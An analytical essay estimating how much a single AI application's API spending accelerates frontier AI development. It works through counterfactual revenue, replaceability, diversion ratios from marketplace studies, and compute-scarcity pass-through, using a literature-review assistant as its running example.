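# How much one AI application speeds up frontier AI: counterfactual and replaceability estimates

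## What is estimated and against what baseline

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. They sell their own chat assistants and also rent out the underlying models through a frontier API, a paid interface that lets another company's software send requests to a model and receive answers. An application is a product built on a frontier API. Its users pay the seller, and the seller pays the lab to use its model instead of training one.

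Labs spend some of the money they receive on building their next models, so an application that brings a lab money could make general AI arrive sooner. This matters to anyone who thinks general AI is already arriving faster than people can prepare for it. The effect to estimate is acceleration, the amount of time by which a given level of general AI capability arrives earlier. A single company's effect could be minutes, days or weeks, and working out which requires a chain of estimates, most of them rough.

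*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of competition in AI markets, has the same two layers. An upstream provider sells API access to downstream developers and also competes with them through its own application. This matters here because a customer who drops a developer's application for the lab's own product still pays the lab.

Suppose a company sells a literature-review assistant, which finds scientific papers on a question, extracts their results and writes a summary, and pays frontier labs $10 million a year for API calls. Elicit is a real product of this kind, though the $10 million is a round number for the arithmetic, not a guess at what Elicit pays. Its founders, Byun and Stuhlmüller, describe it in an essay for the OECD as a research assistant that uses language models to help people search, summarise and understand the scientific literature. In *Radically Better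 Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Byun says individual academics are the largest group of users, and the host says seven of the top twenty life-sciences companies are customers. Stuhlmüller says in the same interview that Elicit gives different tasks to different labs' models, and that he alone spends about $2,000 a week on API calls, so a company's bill can include its staff's own use as well as its customers' requests.

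### Gross and counterfactual contribution

The example company's gross contribution to the labs is the whole $10 million. Its counterfactual contribution is the part of that sum the labs would not have received if the company had never built its product, which can be much smaller. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, an article from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a fundraiser who brings in £1,000. Total giving stays at a roughly constant share of GDP, so the donors would most likely have eventually given that money to another charity. Similarly, without the company's assistant, many customers who need literature reviews would presumably buy another one that rents the same models.

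Carbon accounting uses the same subtraction. Forest Research (2011), the British forestry research agency, uses "additionality" to mean a project's greenhouse-gas savings beyond those that would have happened anyway, and explains that telling the two apart requires a "business as usual" baseline. For an AI application, the counterfactual baseline is what would have happened if the company had not built it.

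The baseline for a literature-review assistant should include similar products that others would build, rather than assume that no such assistants would exist. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect market forces to supply most valuable applications not too long after the underlying models make them viable. They think an extra push might bring forward a product with obvious commercial value by only a few weeks or months, but might bring forward one that is harder to envision or that the market rewards poorly by many months or even years. These estimates are guesses about when the application arrives, not when general AI does. Still, a plausible baseline based on them is that a similar product appears somewhat later and from then on earns much of the same revenue.

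Replaceability is the degree to which others would have produced the same effect without the builder. The standard example is a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations. She seems to save a hundred lives, but someone else would probably have taken the job, so her true impact is smaller. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) warns against stretching this argument, which the charity had itself popularised. The argument shows that the true impact is smaller than it seems, but not by how much, and even half of a large effect is large. Without her, the employer may find no substitute, or only a worse one, and if she takes the job, the person who would have taken it does something else.

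Applications can resist replacement in similar ways. Perhaps no rival serves those customers, or perhaps the rival's product makes fewer API calls for the same job. It could also make more of them, in which case the labs would have earned more had the company never existed. This is a real possibility for a frugal product. Stuhlmüller describes Elicit as already using one capable model that hands simpler tasks to smaller ones, and a customer who ran everything through a lab's largest model instead would send that lab more money. (How far replaceability excuses a builder is a moral question, and a disputed one.)

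### Preventing an event and moving it in time

A few million dollars can at most change when a given level of AI capability arrives, not whether it does. Carl Shulman illustrates this point for science in general with the agronomist Norman Borlaug, whose wheat strains helped almost double production in India and Pakistan between 1965 and 1970. Others would eventually have made Borlaug's discoveries without him, so Shulman credits him with bringing the technology forward by years rather than with making it possible. Even small shifts can matter a lot. Malaria killed over 781,000 people in 2009, and at that rate, ending those deaths a day sooner would save 2,139 lives.

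However, making something happen earlier does not necessarily have a lasting effect. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives the example of Edison, who certainly brought an invention forward, though it is unclear whether doing so had any lasting effect. Similarly, what would be lost if general AI arrived earlier depends on what people would have done with the extra time.

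Cotton-Barratt had quantified the idea in an earlier post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. If a field will solve its problem in year *n* and spends R(*n*) dollars that year, one extra dollar makes the solution arrive 1/R(*n*) years sooner. His rough figure for nuclear fusion is $5 billion a year, so an extra dollar would bring fusion about six thousandths of a second sooner. He makes an exception for problems whose solution is useful only once, such as breaking a cipher to read one message. That exception doesn't cover general AI capability, which people keep using after it arrives.

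### The chain from API spending to time

An application's money reaches research only by way of the labs, so the calculation needs a few more links:

time shift ≈ A(1 − r)(s + v) / (C g)

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | what the application's maker pays frontier labs for API calls | dollars per year |
| r | share of A that the labs would have received anyway | fraction |
| s | research compute that a lab buys out of each extra dollar of revenue | dollars per dollar |
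| v | research compute that a lab buys with the extra investor capital each extra dollar of revenue attracts | dollars per dollar |
| C | what all frontier labs together spend on research compute | dollars per year |
| g | continuous growth rate of C | per year |

The time shift comes out in years. It is the estimate's final output: how much earlier a capability level arrives because the application exists.

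A is the gross contribution, $10 million for the example company. Multiplying it by (1 − r) removes what the labs would have received anyway and leaves net frontier revenue, the money they have only because of this product. Net frontier revenue is $5 million if r is 0.5, $1 million if r is 0.9, and $100,000 if r is 0.99. The estimate is therefore ten times smaller for an almost wholly replaceable product than for a largely replaceable one. Nobody can observe r directly, because it depends on what the labs would have received if the product did not exist.

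The factor s is the share of an additional dollar of revenue that a lab spends on research compute, the computing capacity it uses for experiments and training. The rest pays for salaries, inference (running a trained model to answer requests) and other expenses. This share can differ from the lab's average, since a lab that spends half its budget on research compute won't necessarily spend half of an additional dollar on it.

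Revenue also makes it easier for a lab to raise money. The capital multiplier is the extra lab spending that investors finance for each extra dollar of revenue, and v is the part of that spending that goes to research compute. A lab can spend a revenue dollar only once, so s cannot exceed one, but v can, because investors may put in several dollars today in response to one dollar of sales.

Dividing by C expresses the extra research compute as a proportion of what the labs already buy. C has to include experiments as well as the training runs that yield finished models. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments, so counting only the final training runs would miss more than half of the total and more than double the estimated time shift. C also pools the labs, which assumes that a dollar of research is worth the same at each. That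 assumption is convenient when a product spreads its requests over several labs, but it is probably not quite true.

The growth rate g converts the proportion into time. When spending grows exponentially, a small fractional increase ε puts the labs where they would otherwise have been ε/g years later. If spending doubles every year, g is ln 2, or about 0.69, and one per cent more research compute puts the labs about five days ahead. If it triples every year, g is about 1.10 and the same increase puts them a little over three days ahead. The faster spending grows, the less time a given increase saves, because the labs would have reached that much compute sooner anyway.

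Cotton-Barratt's rule leads to the same formula. If the application's contribution grows in step with C, its total contribution so far is 1/g times its current yearly amount, and dividing that total by C gives the time shift. (The total assumes contributions going back indefinitely, but when spending doubles every year, the last three years make up seven-eighths of it.) The formula overstates the shift if the contribution grows more slowly than C, as when a company's API bill stays at $10 million while the labs' budgets keep doubling.

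The formula also assumes that extra compute is no less useful than the compute the labs already have, and that nothing else limits research. Shulman reports on a panel that made a weaker assumption about HIV vaccine research. The panel considered raising yearly spending from $900 million to $1 billion, against a baseline of 20 to 30 years to a vaccine, and found very large benefits if the increase brought the vaccine forward by about five months. If development time fell in proportion to the budget, the same increase would have saved two to three years.

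### Peripheral applications and applications with spillovers

A product can affect AI progress through its usefulness as well as through the money it pays. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt discuss this in Appendix 1 of Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They had urged people who work on existential risk to build more applications, and the obvious objection was that this might speed up the technology those people worry about.

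In reply, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt divide applications by their distance from AI research. Some, such as automated negotiation tools, are peripheral to it. These tools can speed up the arrival of general AI only by adding to hype and investment, and they can slow it by drawing talented people away from other areas of AI. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think the net effect on timelines is "likely to be very small". They conclude that if an application is chosen well for its benefits, its other effects are very likely bigger than its effect on timelines.

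Other applications have spillovers, since a tool that automates research in one area may help automate research in another. For these, they accept that the effect on timelines could be nontrivial. The decision then requires comparing the expected benefit of having the application sooner with how much better prepared the world would be if general AI came later because the application was delayed. They argue that however undesirable one finds acceleration, the application will probably be worth it in some circumstances, and that going without applications will mean losing more as they come to drive more of what matters in the world. They also note that people disagree about how seriously to take the whole concern, so a single answer may not satisfy every reader.

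Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's verdict on peripheral applications is plausible, but they don't quantify it. Their list of routes also omits the most direct one, the API bill. A negotiation tool with a $10 million annual API bill brings the labs as much gross revenue as a research tool with the same bill, and the chain formula applies to both.

A literature-review assistant is hard to place in this division, since AI researchers read papers too. Ought, the non-profit lab that first built Elicit, acknowledged in its plans for 2022 and beyond that Elicit made some contribution to machine-learning capabilities. It argued that a tool useful enough to speed up that research a lot should also be very useful for AI safety, so the harm and the benefit would grow together. This may well be true of the tool, but the balance depends on who uses it, and Ought admitted that it was not yet doing very well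 at supporting safety research. The formula counts only money, so any help an assistant gives to AI researchers has to be added separately.

The formula also leaves out talent, which may work in the opposite direction, because an engineer who builds a literature-review assistant might otherwise have gone to a frontier lab. It also omits the example that a product sets. A successful product can persuade rivals to build something similar and investors to back them, even if its own API bill is small, but v covers only the capital that follows the labs' revenue. Cotton-Barratt's model leaves out such responses too. He assumes that other funders don't change their behavior, and says that this could be wrong in either direction, because work in an area can attract money by showing that the area is worthwhile or discourage it by using up the best opportunities. Neither talent nor example fits into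 A, s or v, so each needs separate treatment, with evidence about where application companies find their staff and what competitors and investors did after earlier products succeeded.

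## Where the product's customers would have gone instead

If nobody had built the literature-review assistant, some of its customers would have bought a similar product, some would have asked ChatGPT, and some would have kept reading papers unaided. The diversion ratio is economists' term for the share of a product's lost customers who would move to a particular alternative. If the assistant disappeared and 40 of every 100 customers switched to one rival, the diversion ratio to that rival would be 0.4. Customers who would buy no replacement count as market expansion, because they would not be in the market without the product.

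Competition authorities estimate diversion ratios when they assess mergers, often by asking where customers would go if a product's price rose slightly. A small price rise drives away customers who were nearly indifferent between the product and a rival, but removing the product also displaces loyal customers, who may have no close substitute. Since r describes a world without the product, it has to cover both groups, so a diversion ratio from a small price change may overstate it.

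### Turning destinations into r

Without the product, a customer who moved to a rival application on a frontier API would still pay the labs through the new seller, so that customer's share of the product's API bill is not net frontier revenue. The share counts in full if the customer would instead have switched to an open-weight model, built a model in-house, or stopped using AI for the job, because the labs would have lost that money.

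To calculate r, take the share of the API bill that belongs to the customers bound for each destination (*d*). Multiply it by what the labs would have received there for each dollar they now receive through the product (*m*), and add up the results. Here is one invented set of numbers for the example company with its $10 million bill:

| Destination | *d* | *m* | *d* × *m* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
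| Rival application on a frontier API | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Open-weight or in-house model | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| No AI | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (r) | 1.00 | | 0.80 |

With r at 0.8, net frontier revenue is $2 million a year. The shares are fractions of the seller's API bill, not of its customer count. A drug company that screens 50,000 abstracts may cost the seller more in API calls than hundreds of academics who each ask one question a month, so the drug company's alternatives matter more.

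Some customers in the first row would have switched to a lab's own chat assistant, and the lab's extra revenue from them would depend on whether they already had a subscription. A researcher who took out a new subscription would pay the lab the whole fee, which could be more than her API calls used to cost, while an existing subscriber would pay nothing extra. If a quarter of the spending in the first row came from existing subscribers who would have switched this way, r would fall from 0.8 to 0.6 and net frontier revenue would double to $4 million, even though these customers had a good substitute.

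Building in-house is a realistic option for a company with enough engineers. UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* relays a CNBC report that Cursor, a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Politics may limit this option, since Cursor told two congressional committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

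### Rivals that would have paid the labs more

The table sets *m* at 1 for rival applications, meaning that they would have had the same API bill for the same customers. Their bills might have differed, because a bill depends on how many tokens (the fragments of text that labs count to measure usage) a product uses and on the price of the models that process them.

Suppose the assistant sends a model only the relevant paragraphs of each paper and gives easy steps to a small model, while its rivals send whole papers to the largest one. If the rivals would have spent $1.50 for each dollar the assistant spends, r is 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2, and net frontier revenue is minus $2 million. With 80% of the bill going to rivals, the break-even point is $1.25. If the rivals would instead have done the job for half the money, r is 0.4 and the product adds $6 million a year to the labs' revenue.

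Differences of this size are realistic. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used price and usage data from two large marketplaces for AI models, and found that one model can cost up to 100 times as much as another with nearly the same benchmark scores. Two literature-review assistants of similar quality could therefore have very different API bills, so a builder who wants to know r needs to know which models competitors use.

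### A rival that arrives later

The shares in the table also change over time. For example, there may be no rival today, but someone would have independently launched one eight months after the assistant. In the simplest case, no customer would have used AI for the job before the rival launched, and every customer would have used the rival from then on. The labs then receive eight months of extra revenue, about $6.7 million at $10 million a year, and nothing extra after that.

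A rival may instead have to win its customers one by one. If it grows along the same path as the assistant but starts eight months later, it stays eight months behind for as long as the market keeps growing. If their API bills double every year, the rival's bill is always 63% of the assistant's, so r stays at 0.63. With a delay of one month, r is 0.94. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt guess that an extra push brings forward a commercially obvious product by weeks or months. Both delays fit that guess, so r remains quite uncertain.

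Temporary revenue also brings a capability forward by less time than the chain formula implies. Cotton-Barratt's rule divides whatever part of the $6.7 million reaches research by the labs' research spending in the year the capability arrives. If that spending doubles every year and the capability is three years away, the divisor will be eight times today's spending.

### What happened when new models arrived

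Most of the evidence on substitution comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between hundreds of models through a single interface. OpenRouter publishes each model's daily usage. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) used these figures from January to April 2025 to test whether usage of competing models fell as each of three newly released models caught on.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped, while usage of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 showed no obvious change. Google's cheap and fast Gemini 2.0 Flash soon overtook every model in its comparison group, but none of them lost usage. Gemini 2.5 Pro also spread quickly with no visible drop in usage of other models, though the version on offer was free and had usage limits. Fradkin concludes that the Claude release mostly replaced existing demand and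 that the Gemini releases expanded the market.

The conclusion about Gemini is weaker than it looks. Daily usage on OpenRouter grew from around 50 billion tokens to over 250 billion in those three months. In a market growing that fast, a model's usage can stay flat even if it loses many would-be customers, because its usage would otherwise have grown. Fradkin's method also works only if a release neither brings people to OpenRouter nor drives them away. If developers who had been calling Google directly came to OpenRouter to try the new model, their usage would look like new demand even though it was new only to OpenRouter.

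The later study by Demirer and colleagues, which supersedes Fradkin's, tracked six releases on OpenRouter for 20 days on either side of launch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's losses nearly matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains, and much the same happened to 3.7 when Claude 4 Sonnet launched. The Gemini Flash models again took little from other models. Over a longer period, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained market share while DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 flattened out. This is consistent with hidden diversion, but the researchers found no sudden break at the launch that would confirm it.

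The most dramatic case in Demirer and colleagues' study is xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that won a huge market share within a week in August 2025 while usage of the other leading models continued as before. They conclude that it enlarged the market. But the model was free on Roo Code, a popular coding application, so many of the extra tokens presumably brought xAI no revenue. This matters because r depends on dollars, and a market can grow much more in tokens than in dollars.

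Data from Microsoft's Azure cloud show a different pattern. Azure's customers are probably larger and more established companies than OpenRouter's, and the data show which models each firm uses. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of firms using the two models that had been most popular fell immediately and steeply. OpenAI made most of the widely used models on Azure at the time, so this was another case of customers switching products but still paying the same lab.

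Azure's records also show that in mid-2023 more than three-quarters of firms used a single model in a given month. Two years later slightly over half did, but most firms using several models still gave one of them more than 90% of their usage. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. A firm that relies on one model and occasionally tries others probably won't rebuild its system around an open-weight model just because one vendor's application disappears. However, a substantial minority used a second model for at least 15% of their work.

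People who lose an application may not all turn to the cheapest model that could do the job. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost 87% less than proprietary models with the same benchmark scores, but the open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to only 45% in August, and was back at 25% by December. Nagle and Yue, in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), likewise found that users mostly stuck with proprietary models despite the much higher prices. Benchmarks may miss something that customers care about, or customers may distrust the alternatives.

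Where customers would have gone also depends on the kind of work. Of the categories Demirer and colleagues tracked in late 2025, people used the most capable models for programming and science and the least capable for translation. A literature-review assistant's rivals would therefore probably rent strong models too, so the labs would still get the money. A translation tool's customers could more easily end up on an open-weight model.

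### Estimating diversion from prices

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) fits a statistical model of demand to 27 weeks of usage, from August 2025 to February 2026. Such a model treats usage as a series of choices in which people favour cheaper or better products. The simplest version, called a logit, has a well-known flaw. When a product disappears, the logit reassigns its users to all the other products in proportion to their market shares, as if someone who pays for a top proprietary model were no more likely than anyone else to want another one.

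Lisk uses a nested logit model, which sorts products into groups, here proprietary and open-weight. The estimated parameter σ measures how strongly users prefer to stay within a group when they switch products. At σ = 0 the groups make no difference, and as σ approaches 1 almost nobody switches to the other group.

The prices of individual models hardly moved over the period, so Lisk combines models into 20 broader products, such as one company's flagship models or its budget ones. Prices and demand also influence each other. To separate the two effects, Lisk predicts prices and group shares from the number and quality of competing products, and uses only the predicted values. This works if competition affects demand for a product only through its price and group share, which is a strong assumption.

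The estimate of σ is 0.78. On average, a 1% rise in one product's price raises usage of another product in the same group by 0.126% and usage of a product in the other group by 0.008%. The first of these cross-elasticities is about fifteen times the second, so people who leave a proprietary model overwhelmingly choose another proprietary model.

A demand model also needs an outside option, which covers everything a person might do other than use the products in the data. Its size is unknown, and Lisk assumes it accounts for half the market.

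Lisk doesn't report diversion ratios, but they can be calculated from the estimates. In a nested logit, if a product with a very small market share disappeared, the fraction of its users who would move to each option outside its group is (1 − σ) times that option's market share. The outside option would therefore get 0.22 × 0.5, or 11%, of a small proprietary product's users. Open-weight models had about 21% of the tokens in the sample, which is just under 11% of the assumed market, so they would get about 2% of the users. The other 87% would go to other proprietary models.

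Lisk also re-estimated the model with other assumptions about the outside option's market share. The same calculation leaves about 92% of users with proprietary models if that share is a third, and about 95% if it is 60%. Oddly, the figure goes up whether the assumed share is made smaller or larger, and at two-thirds σ exceeds 1 and the model stops making sense. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but most users stay with proprietary models in all the workable versions.

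Not all of the outside option should count as market expansion either, because it includes developers who bypass OpenRouter and pay a lab directly for its API. If half of the 11% did that, about 92% of the spending would remain with proprietary developers.

### Price elasticities and frugal products

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how usage responds to price. They compared companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices, so model quality couldn't explain the differences in usage. A 1% higher price was associated with about 1.1% less usage (elasticities of −1.08 and −1.11 in two versions of the calculation). Some of this response may come from OpenRouter's software, which sends requests to cheaper hosts when users let it choose.

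A customer who leaves one host can get the same model from another. Leaving the whole market means giving up AI, so demand for AI as a whole must respond less to price than demand for a single host does. Demirer and colleagues infer that, at least in the short run, a fall in prices doesn't raise total spending. This suggests that many people would pay somewhat more, or accept a somewhat worse product, rather than give up AI.

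An assistant that needs less computation for each review can charge less, and customers may then order more reviews. Suppose it halves its API cost per review and its price falls in proportion. With an elasticity of −1.11, customers would order a little more than twice as many reviews, and the labs' revenue from them would rise by 8%. With Lisk's average of −0.78, that revenue would fall by 14%. Neither elasticity comes from applications, and by Demirer and colleagues' own reasoning, −1.11 overstates how strongly a whole market responds to price. A product that needs less computation therefore probably reduces the labs' revenue at first. Over several years it could increase that revenue, because firms take time to find new uses for something that has become cheaper.

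### From models to applications

All of these studies measure switching between models, but r depends on switching between applications. A developer on OpenRouter can change models by editing a line of code. A research group that leaves a literature-review assistant may have to move its saved searches, retrain its staff and perhaps get a new contract approved. Some groups won't adopt a replacement, which lowers r.

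On the other hand, r doesn't depend on which rival the customers choose. The money stays in the pool if they switch to any application that rents from a frontier lab, or if they pay more to use a lab's own assistant. If a builder's former customers scatter over a dozen competitors, its diversion ratio to each is low, but its r may still be close to 1. It is hard to say which of these effects is larger, and the answer probably varies by product.

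### Provider cut-offs as natural experiments

The ideal evidence would be records of what an application's customers bought after it suddenly shut down. A loosely similar case seemed about to happen in 2026. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced on 28 August that OpenAI would stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI explained that it couldn't trust the new owner to respect its terms of service.

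The cut-off never took place, so no before-and-after comparison is possible. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended Cursor's access on the day of the deadline, and that on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

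The plans people made for the cut-off still suggest where Cursor's customers would have gone, and most of the options relied on a frontier lab's models. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) notes that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor by paying OpenAI directly at standard prices. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* adds that they could also have gone through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, and quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of user traffic. Anthropic promised to keep adding computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

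OpenAI had also said it would give Cursor no new models during the notice period. If it kept to that, Cursor's users went without Astra, OpenAI's next model, until the December agreement. In that case, Cursor's records could show whether those users switched to Claude, paid OpenAI directly or left for another tool.

Even a completed cut-off would not have measured r, because it would have removed only one of the application's several suppliers. If a user had switched from GPT to Claude within Cursor, the labs as a group would have lost nothing. Anthropic did carry out a similar cut-off in June 2025, when it gave Windsurf, another coding tool, a few days' notice before withdrawing most of the Claude capacity it sold to Windsurf directly. But Windsurf could also offer other labs' models.

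The boycott of ChatGPT in early 2026 was closer to a product closure in one way, because the people who joined it gave up a whole product. But they were protesting against one company, so they may have chosen between its competitors and no AI at all quite differently from customers whose product had closed.

### Business stealing and new products

Economists have long studied the same problem in other industries. Mankiw and Whinston's *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986) analyses business stealing, which occurs when a new company takes some of its sales from competitors. Every sale is a gain for the new company, but the market as a whole grows by less. The labs are like a supplier that sells to all the competitors, so gross and net frontier revenue differ in the same way.

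In a textbook model, the net part shrinks as the number of competitors grows. Suppose that *N* existing companies and a newcomer are identical and sell the same product, each chooses how much to supply, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. The newcomer's entry then raises the total quantity sold by only 1/(*N* + 1) of its own sales. If every company makes the same number of API calls per sale at a fixed API price, r is *N*/(*N* + 1), or 0.8 with four existing competitors and 0.9 with nine. Real applications differ, so more of a newcomer's sales are likely to be new, and the formula probably overstates r.

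Economists measure how much a real product expanded its market by estimating demand and then removing the product from the model. Petrin did this for the minivan in *Quantifying the Benefits of New Products* (2002). He combined sales figures with survey data on which kinds of households bought which vehicles, then estimated what buyers would have chosen, and at what prices, without minivans. Because the survey data link minivans to large families, the model can predict that their buyers would switch to other family vehicles rather than to whichever vehicles sold best.

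Someone could do the same for AI applications with data on which customers buy which products and how many API calls each product makes for them. With less data, a builder can make a partial estimate by asking customers who cancel what they use now, asking new customers what they used before, and comparing its API bill per task with its competitors'. Customers won't always know what they would have done otherwise, but their answers would be about AI applications, which the published studies don't cover.

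### A range for r

For an ordinary commercial application with several competitors, a defensible range for r is 0.7 to 0.95, with 0.85 as a middle value. The example company's net frontier revenue would then be $0.5 million to $3 million a year, with a middle estimate of about $1.5 million. This assumes the labs have enough computing capacity to serve everyone who wants to pay.

This range is a judgement, since no study has measured r for an application. The upper part rests on the textbook case with many competitors and on Lisk's estimates, which imply that about nine-tenths of a small proprietary model's users would choose another proprietary model. The lower part allows for customers who wouldn't bother to switch applications, customers who would fall back on a subscription they already have, and rivals that would have arrived late.

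Some products fall outside this range. A product can have an r of 0.5 or less if it is the first of its kind and hard to think of, if it sells to people who would otherwise not use AI, or if it uses far more tokens than a competitor would need. A tool in a crowded market whose competitors all rent the same models may have an r as high as 0.98. If it also uses fewer tokens than they do, r can exceed 1.

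## What extra demand does when computing capacity is scarce

A lab that has run out of chips can serve a new customer only by taking capacity from other customers or its own research. The range for r left this out, but labs were short of capacity for much of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that, according to the filing, customer demand had consistently exceeded Anthropic's available compute. New customers keep displacing other work until the lab adds capacity, which is slow because it takes chips, memory, a finished building and a power supply, and a shortage of any one delays the rest.

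### The pass-through formula

Economists describe this displacement with two elasticities. The supply elasticity, ε_S, is the percentage by which output grows when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity, ε_D, is the percentage by which purchases change, and since it is negative, the formula uses its absolute value:

share of added demand that becomes added output = ε_S / (ε_S + |ε_D|)

This share is called the pass-through. To derive it, suppose new customers would raise total demand by 1% at the current price. The price then rises by *p* per cent, so producers supply ε_S × *p* per cent more, and demand ends up (1 − |ε_D| × *p*) per cent higher. Supply and demand grow by the same amount when *p* is 1/(ε_S + |ε_D|), so output grows by ε_S/(ε_S + |ε_D|) per cent.

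The OpenRouter estimates of demand elasticity are 1.11 and 0.78 in absolute value, so these examples use 1. The supply elasticities are illustrative, not measured. If labs can get only a little more out of their existing data centres, the supply elasticity might be 0.25, which gives a pass-through of 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.20. If a new application uses 100 million tokens, total output then rises by 20 million and other customers use 80 million fewer. Over several years, companies can build more data centres and chip factories, so the supply elasticity might be 3, which gives a pass-through of 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75.

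The formula comes from the standard model of supply and demand, and public-finance economists use the same ratio to work out how much of a sales tax reaches buyers as a higher price. The agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk used the two elasticities to estimate how much production falls when someone gives up an animal product. When one person stops buying chicken, the price falls slightly and other people buy more, so production falls by less than that person used to eat. Tomasik (2009), in *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound*, lists the results from a draft of their book. Giving up a pound of milk cuts production by 0.56 pounds, a pound of beef by 0.68 and a pound of chicken by 0.76, while giving up one egg cuts it by 0.91 eggs. Animal Charity Evaluators similarly used supply and demand elasticities to estimate how newspaper coverage of a ballot measure on farm animals affected egg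 production.

The results depend on how long producers have to respond. A forum post, *How much does consumption affect production?*, objects that an uneaten chicken goes to the next-highest bidder only in the short run, because farmers won't keep raising chickens at a loss. The post predicts that if vegetarianism halved demand, production would eventually fall by about half, not the 38% implied by a pass-through of 0.76. Similarly, the pass-through for computing capacity could be close to 1 given enough years, unless electricity or another input stays scarce.

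### Rationing at a fixed price

In the formula, the price rises until customers want no more than producers can supply. Frontier labs instead post a price list and, when capacity runs short, impose rate limits, which cap how much each customer can use. When a new image generator overwhelmed OpenAI's chips in March 2025, chief executive Sam Altman announced temporary limits, including three images a day for free users (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic even made its models cheaper during the shortage. According to Tom's Hardware, the company says that a task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, than with Opus 5, partly because of a lower price.

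The formula also counts tokens rather than revenue, which is what pays for research. If prices did adjust, with a supply elasticity of 0.25 and a demand elasticity of 1, each 1% of added demand would raise the price by 0.8% and output by 0.2%, so total spending would rise by 1%. Existing customers would use fewer tokens but pay more for each, leaving their total spending unchanged. All of the new customers' spending would therefore be extra revenue, even though four-fifths of their tokens would otherwise have gone to existing customers.

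When labs ration capacity, they may gain nothing from a new application. If a lab at full capacity takes one on and throttles another customer who pays the same rates, it sells the same number of tokens at the same price. In effect, r is 1 until more capacity arrives. The lab earns more if it instead cuts back free users or takes the capacity from its own researchers. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply an application's API bill by 0.20, whether or not prices adjust.

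### Taking capacity from research

Anthropic describes its compute in a filing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware. Chips used to serve API requests one day can run experiments the next, so a surge in customer demand can slow research.

During the image boom, OpenAI borrowed computing capacity from its research division and slowed the release of new features, according to Sam Altman's account in Okemwa's *Sam Altman says "OpenAI was forced to do a lot of unnatural things"*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later described the decision as "sacrificing the future for the present". But a viral image tool is an extreme case, because demand jumped within days. A literature-review assistant gains customers over months, so a lab has time to plan for them.

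Over a whole year, the growth of OpenAI's fleet affected how much compute research got more than the way the company divided it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that research and training took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, down from a larger share in 2024. But the fleet more than quadrupled between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, and half of the later fleet was over twice the whole of the earlier one, so research had far more compute despite its smaller share.

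Anthropic seems to have protected its research from customer demand. In the first half of 2026, less than a third of its compute spending went to serving customers, even though it had more demand than it could meet. It could have moved chips from research to paying customers but mostly didn't, so one more customer probably displaced other customers rather than experiments.

The evidence from Google is harder to interpret. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research. Noam Shazeer, a researcher whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back, left for OpenAI shortly after telling one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. The report doesn't say that the other project served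 customers, so this may have been a dispute between researchers.

Some API traffic can't take computing capacity from a lab's research, because it runs on machines that a cloud company controls. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a lab may be unable to reassign such machines. This traffic may not bring the lab any money either. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from its models that Microsoft hosts, so a builder who rents GPT through Microsoft may do almost nothing to slow or speed up OpenAI's research.

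### The shortage of 2026

The scarcity of GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, is visible in their rental prices. Nvidia makes most GPUs, and by October 2026 renting its H100 on a one-year contract cost 60% more than a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times. The hourly price of the newer B300 rose from $4.55 to $7.72 in about the same period, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Even Nvidia's researchers couldn't get all the GPUs they wanted, one of their managers told Fortune (2026). Cloud companies began to insist on multi-year contracts, often with as much as 30% due up front.

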